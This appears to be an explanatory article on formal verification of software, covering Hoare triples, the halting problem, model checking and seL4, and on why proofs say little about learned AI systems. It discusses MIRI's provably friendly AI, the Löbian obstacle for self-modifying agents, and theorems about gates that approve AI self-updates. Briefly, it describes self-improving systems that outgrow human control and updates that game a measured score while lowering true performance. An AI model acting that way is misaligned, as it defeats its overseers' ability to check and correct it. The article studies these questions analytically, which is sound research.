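# Can software be proven safe? Formal verification of programs and its limits for learned systems

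## What a proof about a program says, and the claim that AI could be proved friendly

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program meets its specification, a precise statement in logic of what the program must or must not do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to try. The idea is about as old as the stored-program computer. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to three papers, by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969).

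For most of the time since then, only a small number of specialists used the method, because writing the proofs took so much labour. AI systems can now do much of that work. Since at least the early 2000s, some researchers have also hoped to use proof to make AI itself safe. Whether that hope is reasonable depends largely on what a proof about a program establishes, as a one-line program can show.

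### The absolute value, proved and then broken

The absolute value function returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. One property a user would want is that the result is never negative.

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for such statements. A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, which must hold before the program runs, the program itself, and a postcondition, which will hold when the program finishes. Hoare put the braces around the program. The modern form, as in the course notes of Simon Fraser University, puts them around the two conditions. For the absolute value the triple is:

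```
{ x is any integer }
if x < 0 then r := −x else r := x
{ r ≥ 0 }
```

The symbol := means "store this value in". Under Hoare's axiom for that operation, whatever is to be true of r after r := −x must already be true of −x before it. The proof has two cases. If x is negative, the program stores −x, and the negative of a negative integer is positive, so r is at least 0. If x is not negative, the program stores x, which the branch condition guarantees is at least 0. Every integer falls under one case or the other, so a proof of a few lines covers infinitely many inputs.

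The theorem is true but weaker than it looks, because a program that ignored x and always returned 7 would satisfy the same triple. To exclude that program, whoever writes the specification has to add that r equals x or −x.

Hoare's own example has a different gap, because his proof doesn't show that the program finishes. The program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y, counting the subtractions in q and leaving the remainder in r. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that when the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, subtracting it changes nothing and the loop runs forever. The theorem is still true, because it concerns only what holds if the program finishes. Logicians call this partial correctness. Hoare described the result as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness.

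Both of those gaps are in the specification. Another kind appears when the absolute-value function runs on a real machine, because a processor does not store integers of unlimited size. The usual 32-bit format holds whole numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so it has one more negative number than positive numbers. If x is −2,147,483,648, the function negates it, and the right answer would be 2,147,483,648, which is one more than the format can hold. On most processors the result wraps round to the other end of the range, −2,147,483,648, so the function returns a negative number and the postcondition is false.

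The proof contains no mistake, but it describes a model of the machine in which integers have no size limit. Its step from "x is negative" to "−x is positive" holds for all integers but fails for one value in 32-bit arithmetic.

Hoare saw the difficulty in 1969 and listed three ways in which a machine might treat a result too large to store. Carried over to the absolute value, they give different verdicts:

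| What the machine does on overflow | Result for x = −2,147,483,648 | Is the triple true? |
|---|---|---|
| The operation has no result and the program never completes | None | Yes, but only because the program never finishes on this input |
| It substitutes the largest number it can store | 2,147,483,647 | Yes, though the answer is off by one |
| It wraps round | −2,147,483,648 | No |

Hoare advised choosing the axiom that matches the machine and stating it among the conditions for using the program. Here an engineer could narrow the precondition to x > −2,147,483,648, so that whoever calls the function must exclude that value, or change the program to return its result in a wider format.

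A proof about a program means what it seems to mean only if everything in its trusted base is right. The trusted base includes the specification, the model of the machine, the program that checked the proof, and the hardware. It also includes the compiler, which translates source code into the binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs, unless somebody has proved the compiler correct. Hoare looked forward to proofs of the program, the compiler and the circuits, which would leave a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

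*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on verified compilers, describes a current version of that plan. An AI system writes both the program and its proof, a checker confirms the proof, and a verified compiler produces the binary. The author concludes that the user has to trust only the specification and the proof checker. But the user also seems to have to trust somebody's description of what each machine instruction does, because the theorem about the compiler rests on it. The absolute-value function failed at this point.

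### Testing

Most programmers still gain confidence in a program the way Hoare described in 1969, by testing it rather than proving it correct. They run it on some inputs and look at the results, and once it has worked on a reasonably wide variety of cases, they believe it will always work.

Testing checks a sample of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them. The 32-bit absolute value function fails on exactly one of its 4,294,967,296 possible inputs, so a million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of finding the fault. An experienced tester would try the extreme values first and find it at once, and it would also be feasible to test all four billion cases. Exhaustive testing is not feasible for a function of two 64-bit numbers, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, they would take some 10^22 years.

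A test runs on the real machine, with the real compiler and arithmetic, so it can expose errors in a proof's model of the system that the proof itself cannot.

### How people and machines find proofs

No procedure can settle every question about every program, for reasons that go back to Turing, and verifiers get round this in different ways.

In interactive proof, a person builds the argument inside a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. The user types a command, for instance to split the problem into the cases x < 0 and x ≥ 0, and the assistant displays what remains to be proved. A small program within the assistant, the proof checker, confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, whether a student or an AI system. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* traces these tools from Nicolaas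 de Bruijn's Automath in 1967 through Robin Milner's LCF in the 1970s to Coq in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986. They can express nearly any mathematics, but writing the proofs has always taken a lot of human effort.

Automatic solvers need no guidance but can handle only certain kinds of question. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and searches for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic, including the fixed-width arithmetic of processors. To verify a program, the engineer has the solver search for a failure, in this case an x for which the function returns a number below 0. If x ranges over the integers, the solver finds none, and since it has ruled out every possibility, that result is a proof. If x is a 32-bit number that wraps round, the solver finds −2,147,483,648. An input like this, on which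 a system violates its specification, is called a counterexample, and the engineer can use it to locate the fault.

Model checking suits systems that move from state to state, such as a communication protocol, a lift controller or a circuit. The engineer describes the states and the permitted moves between them, and the model checker then checks every state the system can reach for violations of the specification. Suppose two programs share a printer, and each is idle, waiting or printing, which makes nine combinations. The checker either confirms that the system can never reach the one in which both are printing, or lists the steps that lead there. This becomes difficult when there are many states. A system with 32 on-off switches can have more than four billion, and each further switch doubles the count, so much of the research on model checking is about handling many states at once.

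A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so a tool that always returned "don't know" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts.

A more realistic example is a tool that records only the range of each number. If x lies between 0 and 10, the tool works out that x − x lies between −10 and 10. It cannot prove that x − x is 0 because it doesn't record that both x's are the same number. The tool is fast and sound, but incomplete. Soundness also depends on how a tool models the program's numbers. A verifier that treats every number as an unbounded integer is sound for such integers, but it will approve an absolute-value function that fails on a 32-bit processor.

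### Systems whose behaviour lies in their weights

In all these examples a programmer wrote the rules, and the proof followed them branch by branch. A learned system's behaviour depends mainly on numbers set in training. In a neural network these numbers are the weights, also called parameters. A short program multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple operation, and repeats. That operation is often the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

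Two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value. The first receives x multiplied by 1, the second receives x multiplied by −1, and the network multiplies each output by 1 and adds them. For x = 5 the ReLUs output 5 and 0, and for x = −5 they output 0 and 5, so the sum is 5 both times. If the weight on the second output is changed from 1 to −1, the network returns its input unchanged, and "the result is at least 0" fails for every negative number. The program is the same in both cases. An engineer could prove that it multiplies and adds correctly, and the proof would hold for both sets of weights.

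A person can read off what a network with four weights does and prove it. Large language models have billions of weights, set by a training procedure through many small adjustments, and no programmer chose any of them to carry out a rule. Often there is also no formula to prove. "Returns the absolute value" is easy to write as a logical formula, but nobody knows how to write "gives honest advice" as a condition on a network's numerical output.

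### Yudkowsky, MIRI and "provably friendly" AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was the best-known early advocate of using proof to make AI safe. Writing years before large trained networks came to dominate the field, he expected an advanced AI to improve itself by rewriting its own code. The institute used the term "Friendly AI" for an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable through such rewriting.

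The clearest early statement is a mailing-list comment that Yudkowsky made in September 2005, preserved in a footnote to Luke Muehlhauser's October 2013 article for MIRI, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky drew a comparison with processor design, where no known algorithm could prove a processor correct on its own, but a machine could verify the proof if humans supplied the intermediate steps. Proof could not give certainty, since nobody can prove that the axioms are consistent, but Yudkowsky valued it because its reliability does not fall with length. If the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that could reason at least as well as a human mathematician would be able to make provably correct rewrites of itself.

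This seemed important because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. Suppose that each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The goals then have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million rewrites, and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post announcing research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, argues more generally that the total risk of catastrophe must not include a separate risk for each self-modification, and that statistical testing always leaves one. An error in the axioms, by contrast, is a single risk that all the rewrites share. The post disclaims any "chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

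Yudkowsky used stronger wording in late 2008, during a long public debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might outgrow human control. *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* describes several ways events could go. In the "major nightmare scenario", programmers who understand little about intelligence build a crude but fast system that improves itself until it is far beyond them. In the hopeful scenario, programmers who do understand intelligence build a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". Yudkowsky could see no other way to aim precisely enough to get a Friendly AI, and imagined such a mind putting off an improvement because its goal system was not yet verified enough. The passage gives no method for building such a mind.

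In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) used the chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate what a proof about an AI could cover. Nobody could establish by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might well show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. They argued that a guarantee about an AI could similarly cover what the AI is trying to do, given what it knows, but not how things turn out. They thought strong guarantees of this kind were possible because code runs on a chip, which is an almost perfectly deterministic environment, whereas its effects occur in a world that nobody can fully describe.

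Critics nonetheless often accused Yudkowsky of promising a "provably friendly" AI, and Muehlhauser wrote the 2013 article partly to clear this up. It begins with an example from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break a certain encryption system could also factor large numbers, which mathematicians believe is infeasible, so the system was considered "provably secure". Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Rabin's theorem was correct, but its formal definition of security didn't cover this kind of attack.

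Muehlhauser drew two reasons from this why no system is provably secure, safe or friendly in the strongest sense. People can never be completely certain that the formal specification captures everything they care about. They can also never be completely certain that the proof is free of error, as mistakes in published security proofs have shown. Proof checkers have made the worry about errors much smaller, because a small program that many people have examined now checks each proof, but nothing comparable exists for specifications. Muehlhauser expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security because it involves a lot of philosophy, at which "humans are notoriously bad".

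In a footnote on what "provable" had meant, Muehlhauser wrote that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly" anywhere. He guessed that any such talk referred to proofs about the AI's internal structure, meant to raise confidence in it, rather than proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. A year later he added several passages that a reader had sent in. One of them, from October 2008, uses the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, so the critics had some grounds in the wording. But the fuller statements of 2005 and 2010 support Muehlhauser's reading.

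Muehlhauser's article for MIRI also sums up the institute's position with the slogan that a proven system might work and an unproven one "definitely won't work". The first claim follows from everything above, but the article gives no argument for the second. The arithmetic of repeated rewrites gives the second claim some support only for an AI that alters itself many times with nobody able to catch and undo a bad change. A note also qualifies the slogan, since MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AI. Perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough for proofs of correctness.

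Even designing a provably stable successor turned out to be hard. The 2013 research concerned "tiling" agents, which approve building successors like themselves, with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the obvious design, an agent accepts a successor once it has proved that the successor will act well. Because the successor also acts on proofs, the agent needs to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents a consistent system of the usual kind from establishing this about itself.

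*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that agents that reason in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify even obviously correct changes to themselves. If the designer simply builds in the trust they lack, they trust too much. An agent that has to press a button at some point can then leave it to its next version, which leaves it to the next, and so on. Each version "proves" that the button will get pressed, but none presses it. The paper offers partial solutions, as did Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013, whose work left open the case of agents that reason with probabilities.

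In the discussion under the *Tiling Agents* post, one reader raised a more practical objection: there were so many possible designs for an advanced AI, perhaps ten billion of roughly equal likelihood, that work on any single formal model would almost certainly prove irrelevant, and it might be better to wait until people could see what such an AI looked like. Yudkowsky replied that one has to start somewhere, and that even an unrealistic model lets researchers state exactly what they cannot yet do. The reader has proved closer to right on the narrow question of which design would arrive, since the most capable systems today are learned and no programmer wrote their goals as code.

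Research on tiling continues. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties an agent would have no motive to change in itself. MIRI now also works on policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for its technical governance team by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can proceed without catastrophic risk.

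### Three claims to keep apart

A person who calls an AI system "provably safe" may mean that its code meets its specification. Verifiers routinely prove such claims, and anyone who doubts one can check the trusted base for a weak point, as with the 32-bit numbers.

Or the person may mean that the specification captures safety. No theorem can settle whether it does, because that requires comparing a formula with what people want. The function that always returns 7 meets a specification somebody might have thought adequate, and Rabin's system met one that experts did think adequate. In both cases somebody had to notice what was missing, as Rivest did, and more computing power or a better proof assistant would not have helped.

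The boldest claim is that the same can be done for learned behaviour. Recent proposals to surround AI with machine-checkable proofs, such as *Provably safe systems* (2023) by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, have to deal with this claim, as did the institute's own plan. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in 2010 that human values might be too complicated to write down and that an AI might have to learn them by observing people. A proof about the code of such an AI would cover the learning procedure but leave open what values the AI learned. The Deep Blue comparison has the same problem. Programmers wrote Deep Blue's search, so an inspector can find it in the code and check what it searches for. With a trained network, the inspector would first have to work out from the weights whether the network searches for anything.

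## What theorems say about proving programs correct

Sceptics about proving software safe often cite theorems from the 1930s and 1950s. These theorems concern methods that must work on every program, or logical systems applied to themselves, and an engineer with one program to verify usually needs neither. The theorems matter more for an AI that has to approve its own successor.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

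The main argument goes back to a paper that Turing published in 1936–37. In its modern form it is about whether a program ever finishes. Suppose somebody has written a program H that reads the text of any program and always returns the correct answer, either "halts" or "runs forever". Somebody else can then write a program G:

```
run H on the text of G
if the answer is "halts" then loop forever
else stop
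```

Standard techniques give a program access to its own text, so G can be built if H exists. G loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

Running a program can still confirm that it halts, because if it does, anyone who waits long enough will see it stop. But if it is still running after a year, they can't tell from that whether it will halt the next day.

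Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, covers any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the text, such as whether a program contains an "if", which anyone can check by reading it.

The proof turns any such algorithm into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program computes squares. To find out whether program A halts on input i, we could write a program T that takes a number n, runs A on i, ignores the result, and returns n × n. If A halts on i, T computes squares. If A runs forever, T never returns anything. We could therefore use the tool's answer about T to determine whether A halts, without running T. For the property "never does harm", T would run A on i and then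 do something harmful, so T is harmless exactly when A runs forever.

No verifier for arbitrary programs can be both sound and complete. A sound verifier that always finishes must answer "don't know" about some programs.

### One program at a time

None of this prevents a proof about a particular program. Consider a loop that starts with some positive whole number n:

```
while n > 0:
    n := n − 1
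```

Each pass lowers n by 1, and the loop stops when n reaches 0, so it finishes after exactly n passes. The same reasoning shows that Hoare's division program, which runs forever when y is 0, finishes under the precondition that y is greater than 0. The remainder then falls on every pass, and the loop stops before the remainder can become negative.

The next loop is hardly longer:

```
while n > 1:
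    if n is even then n := n / 2 else n := 3 × n + 1
```

Suppose a loop halves n when n is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 when n is odd, and stops when n reaches 1. The Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 1930s, is that this loop stops for every positive whole starting number. It is hard to prove because n goes up as well as down. Starting from 27, n climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Computers have tried every starting number up to at least 2^68, and the loop stopped each time, but that doesn't prove it stops for all larger numbers.

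A programmer who wants to prove a program correct can usually avoid loops of the second kind. Most programmers have some idea of why their loops stop, and a proof makes that idea precise. Some languages require such a proof. Rocq, for instance, accepts a function only if it can confirm that the function always finishes, so it rejects some functions that would have finished. Automatic tools can also prove that a good deal of ordinary code terminates. Microsoft's T2, for example, has proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return.

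### State explosion

Strictly speaking, the halting problem is solvable on a real computer. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so a program running without outside input must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. A model checker could in principle follow the program until it stops or repeats a state.

Checking every possible state is useless as a general method because the number of states doubles with each added bit, a problem researchers call state explosion. With 64 bits there are about 1.8 × 10^19 states, and a checker that examined a billion a second would need about 584 years. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For one kilobyte of memory, the number of states is 2,467 digits long.

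An invariant lets a proof cover all those states without checking each one. It is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step of the program, so it must be true in every state the program can reach. Two programs sharing a printer, each idle, waiting or printing, have nine possible combinations of states. A thousand programs have 3^1000, a number with 478 digits. Suppose there is one token, which a program must take before printing and return afterwards. The invariant is that the number of free tokens plus the number of programs printing equals 1. It holds at the start, when the token is free and no program is printing. Taking the token lowers the first number by 1 and raises the second by 1, and returning it does the reverse. Since the number of free tokens can't be negative, two programs can never print at once. The proof stays the same length however many programs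 share the printer.

Someone has to find the invariant, and Rice's theorem implies that no method will always find it. It was easy in the printer example because the token's designer had this purpose in mind, but a trained network has no such designer. But one pass through a network takes a fixed number of steps and always finishes, so verifying it is limited only by the amount of computation, not by the halting problem or Rice's theorem.

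### Gödel, Löb and the AI that builds its successor

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of axioms that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove the formula expressing its own consistency. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. This result, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, rarely matters to someone verifying a sorting program, who is willing to assume that arithmetic is consistent.

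Löb's theorem is a close relative and causes the trouble for self-modifying agents. Take a system T of this kind and any statement P. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. One would like T to prove the first of these for every P, since it only expresses that T's proofs can be relied on. But T can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway. The proof takes four steps:

1. Construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods make such self-reference possible.
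2. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, and putting this together with L gives P. So T proves P. All of this reasoning can take place inside T.
3. T has therefore proved "if T proves L, then T proves P". By assumption it also proves "if T proves P, then P". Together these give "if T proves L, then P", which is L.
4. So T proves L. It then also proves that it proves L, and therefore it proves P.

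Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is "0 = 1". If a system T proved its own consistency, it would prove that T never proves 0 = 1, and hence "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1.

A tiling agent acts only when it has a proof in T that its action is safe, and it runs into this problem when it considers a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because a more capable successor will think of actions that the first agent has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require any solution to respect this limit, which they call the Vingean principle. The agent must therefore prove in T that, for every action b, if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe. But by Löb's theorem, applied to each action, T would then prove that every action is safe. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls this the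 "Löbian obstacle".

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so each agent could build a successor that reasons from weaker axioms. But the agents would then lose reasoning power with each generation. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions, found by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, that avoid this decline. In both, each agent in an endless line can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper also suggests a more modest remedy, forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to find proofs. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean preventing it from changing parts of its own code.

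*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid this inconsistency. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Löb's theorem also doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, so the obstacle it creates is gone for them. Results for such agents are still preliminary. Demski and two co-authors sketched some in 2025. One concerns an agent that chooses in advance a policy for every situation it might meet. If its rewards depend only on how it behaves, not on how it is built, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The researchers found this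 unsatisfying, because an agent that has decided everything beforehand never has to trust a later version of itself. Their result for agents that decide as they go needs the further assumption that the agent's separate choices already fit together well, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable".

Gödel's theorem may never have been the barrier it seemed. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense David Hilbert originally intended. Gödel's formula expresses consistency as a single statement about all numbers. Artemov instead treats it as an endless series of statements, one for each possible proof, that this proof doesn't end in a contradiction. A "selector proof" gives a procedure that proves each statement in the series, along with a proof that the procedure always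 works. Artemov accepts Gödel's mathematics but disputes what people concluded from it. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2026) concludes that this approach removes "perceived logical barriers" to self-verifying AI.

Selector proofs probably don't remove the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff met. Artemov says that they add no new theorems to arithmetic. They show that for every x, arithmetic proves F(x). The agent needs to conclude from this that "for every x, F(x)", and Löb's theorem blocks that kind of step. An agent can accept any particular proof its successor gives it, but it can't endorse all of them in advance. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) also finds a "firm upper limit" on Artemov's programme, but treats selector proofs as a useful tool for logicians.

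An agent might instead leave the decision to a gate, a separate program such as a test suite or a reward model that accepts or rejects each proposed update. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Their proof builds an update that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. They acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. They also show that the result holds even if the gate can use randomness and make errors up to a third of the time.

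For safety, though, approving a harmful update is worse than rejecting a beneficial one. A gate that rejects every update never approves a harmful one, so the theorem rules out only gates that are safe and also approve every beneficial update. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can have both guarantees if it considers a finite number of proposals and judges each on a limited run. These guarantees cover only the score on that run, and the paper constructs a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering true performance.

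### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit that does not depend on self-reference or computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan encodes the input, the output and a formal policy for one interaction with an AI system as a string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

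The argument first assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, compliant interactions make up at least some fixed fraction of all strings of that length. There are too few short programs to produce them all, so some compliant interactions must be very complex. This part is sound, and the assumption is reasonable for many policies.

The main theorem is that for large enough n, a sound verifier cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" for any x. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, and then output x. The length of that program grows only with the number of digits in n, so for large n it would be shorter than n, and K(x) > n would be false. The theorem is correct, and it is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem with P(x) added.

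Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions above a certain complexity, but that doesn't follow. The verifier can't prove that x is complex, but it may still be able to prove that x is compliant. Suppose the policy is that the first bit of the output must be 0. About half of all outputs comply, and some of those are enormously complex, yet a verifier can certify any of them by reading one bit. The same holds for any policy that a program can check by calculation, which would include a minimum stopping distance calculated from recorded speeds and positions. The paper's own remedy is to attach to each output a proof that it complies, but if the conclusion were right, some complex compliant interactions would have no such proof.

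For some policies, such as "the output is a program that never halts", no verifier can certify every compliant case, but this already follows from the halting problem. The formal definition of safety, P(x), is also narrower than the usual one because it concerns a single past interaction, whereas people who ask whether an AI system is safe mostly want to know about future ones.

### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

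Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the qualities in their title. Their definitions are as follows:

| Word | Formal definition |
|---|---|
| Safe | The system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know" |
| Trusted | People assume that the system is safe |
| AGI | Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too |

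The proof resembles Turing's. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs always finish, and suppose for simplicity that A itself always finishes. Now consider a program that runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if A answers that the program finishes, and otherwise stops. If A is safe, it can't answer that the program finishes, because the program would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So the program stops. A human who assumes that A is safe has therefore proved that the program finishes, but A can never give that answer, so A is not an AGI by the definition.

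The mathematics is right, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that the human trusts A. Strictly, the human has proved only that if A is safe, this program finishes, and nothing prevents A from proving that too. Because the human trusts A to be safe, the human can then conclude that the program finishes, but A can't draw that conclusion and stay safe. The difference arises because the program refers to A, and has little to do with intelligence. Someone could equally write a program that waits for a certain mathematician's verdict and loops forever if she says it finishes. If she never makes mistakes, she can't give that verdict, but an AI system that assumed she never makes mistakes could. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and they distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's older claim that Gödel's theorem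 shows human minds are more than machines.

They also point out that training a new system to recognise the troublesome program would not solve the problem, because the new system would have a troublesome program of its own. The result concerns a worst case, but they suggest that general-purpose systems might meet problems that refer to the systems themselves. The result also holds for finite running times. For any time limit, there is a program that will not finish within it if A is safe. A human can show this in a few lines, but A needs almost the whole of that time to reach the answer.

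The definitions of "safe" and "trust" are far from their ordinary meanings. A system that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would still count as safe, while a single arithmetic error would make it unsafe. People usually trust a doctor without assuming that the doctor is never wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan relax the requirement in a second theorem, where the system's probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. But this must hold for every program on which the system ever gives an answer, whereas a weather forecaster counts as well calibrated if the forecasts are right on average.

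"AGI" is the most demanding of the three, since a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. The authors say that readers may prefer to call it superintelligence, and they accept that real deployments can rely on looser meanings of safety and trust, to which the theorem doesn't apply. A verifier that answered "don't know" about the program built to defeat it, but answered correctly about every other program, would fail their test for AGI and still be far better than any verifier in use.

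## Systems that people verified by hand, and what it cost

In practice, labour has been a bigger obstacle to verification than any theorem. In the late 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix. After five person-years it had finished 90 per cent of the specification and 20 per cent of the proofs, and the simplifications that made the proofs feasible had made the kernel about ten times slower. By 2009 the projects behind seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler, had done much better, and their software was fast enough for practical use.

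### seL4 and refinement

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so any mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. A microkernel keeps this part small by handling only memory management, processor sharing and message passing between programs, and leaving the rest, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. seL4 is a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first formal proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires.

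They worked in Isabelle, with three descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how they differ:

| Description | Size in Isabelle | What it contains about the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | The kernel may pick any thread that is ready to run, or stay idle |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | It searches queues of threads in order of priority |
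| C code, translated into Isabelle | 15,000 lines | It does this with pointers and linked lists |

One description refines another if it does only what the other permits. To prove this, the team chose a relation R that connects each state s of the detailed description with the states σ of the simpler one that represent the same situation. They then showed that:

```
if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed description can step from s to s′,
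then the simpler one permits a step from σ to some σ′
for which R(s′, σ′) holds
```

Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. If the C code and the abstract specification start in related states, their states stay related after every step, however long the kernel runs.

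Any Hoare triple proved about the abstract specification therefore holds for the C code too, which is about three times as long. The team also proved that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always returns from a system call. Their model lets user programs do anything, so these results hold even if those programs are malicious.

Most of the work went into proving more than 150 invariants. In the proof that connects the two specifications, invariants took 80 per cent of the effort. One invariant is that if an object x in the kernel refers to an object y, then there is a way to get from y back to x. The kernel relies on this when it deletes y, because it has to find and clear every reference to y.

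Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic might describe the result as a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They replied in part by proving security properties of the specification itself. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes this work. One of these properties is integrity, which means that a program can change data only if the system's access policy authorises it to. Because integrity carries over to the C code through refinement, they needed to prove it only for the abstract specification. The proof took 7.4 person-months, which they estimated was at most a tenth of what a direct proof about the C code would have taken.

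Confidentiality was harder because refinement doesn't preserve it automatically. If the specification lets the kernel run any thread that is ready, an implementation could choose the thread according to a secret and still satisfy the specification, but another program could learn the secret by watching which thread ran. The team had to rewrite the abstract specification to remove such choices, and then repair the existing proofs. This work, the confidentiality proof itself and a change to the scheduler took another 40.7 person-months in total.

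### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code, so the compiler still had to be trusted. The 2014 work removed that requirement for some builds. The team translated the C code and the binary into a common notation, one function at a time, and used two SMT solvers to prove that each pair matched. With the GCC compiler at a modest optimisation setting, this worked for every function in the original proof except those that deal directly with the hardware. At the higher setting normally used for the kernel, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. Users who wanted the full result had to accept a kernel typically 15 to 25 per cent slower. They also had to trust the matching tool and the solvers, which is much less than trusting a whole compiler.

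The project publishes the remaining assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- The assembly code is correct. It handles entry to and exit from the kernel and some direct access to hardware.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel have left it in a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
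- No device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices, such as many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so somebody has to verify their drivers too.
- For confidentiality only, secrets leak through no channel that the model leaves out. The project says outright that this one is false, because a program can sometimes infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

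The kernel's own use of virtual memory is less clear-cut. The team proved a list of conditions under which the kernel's view of memory is reliable, but Isabelle did not require the list to be complete.

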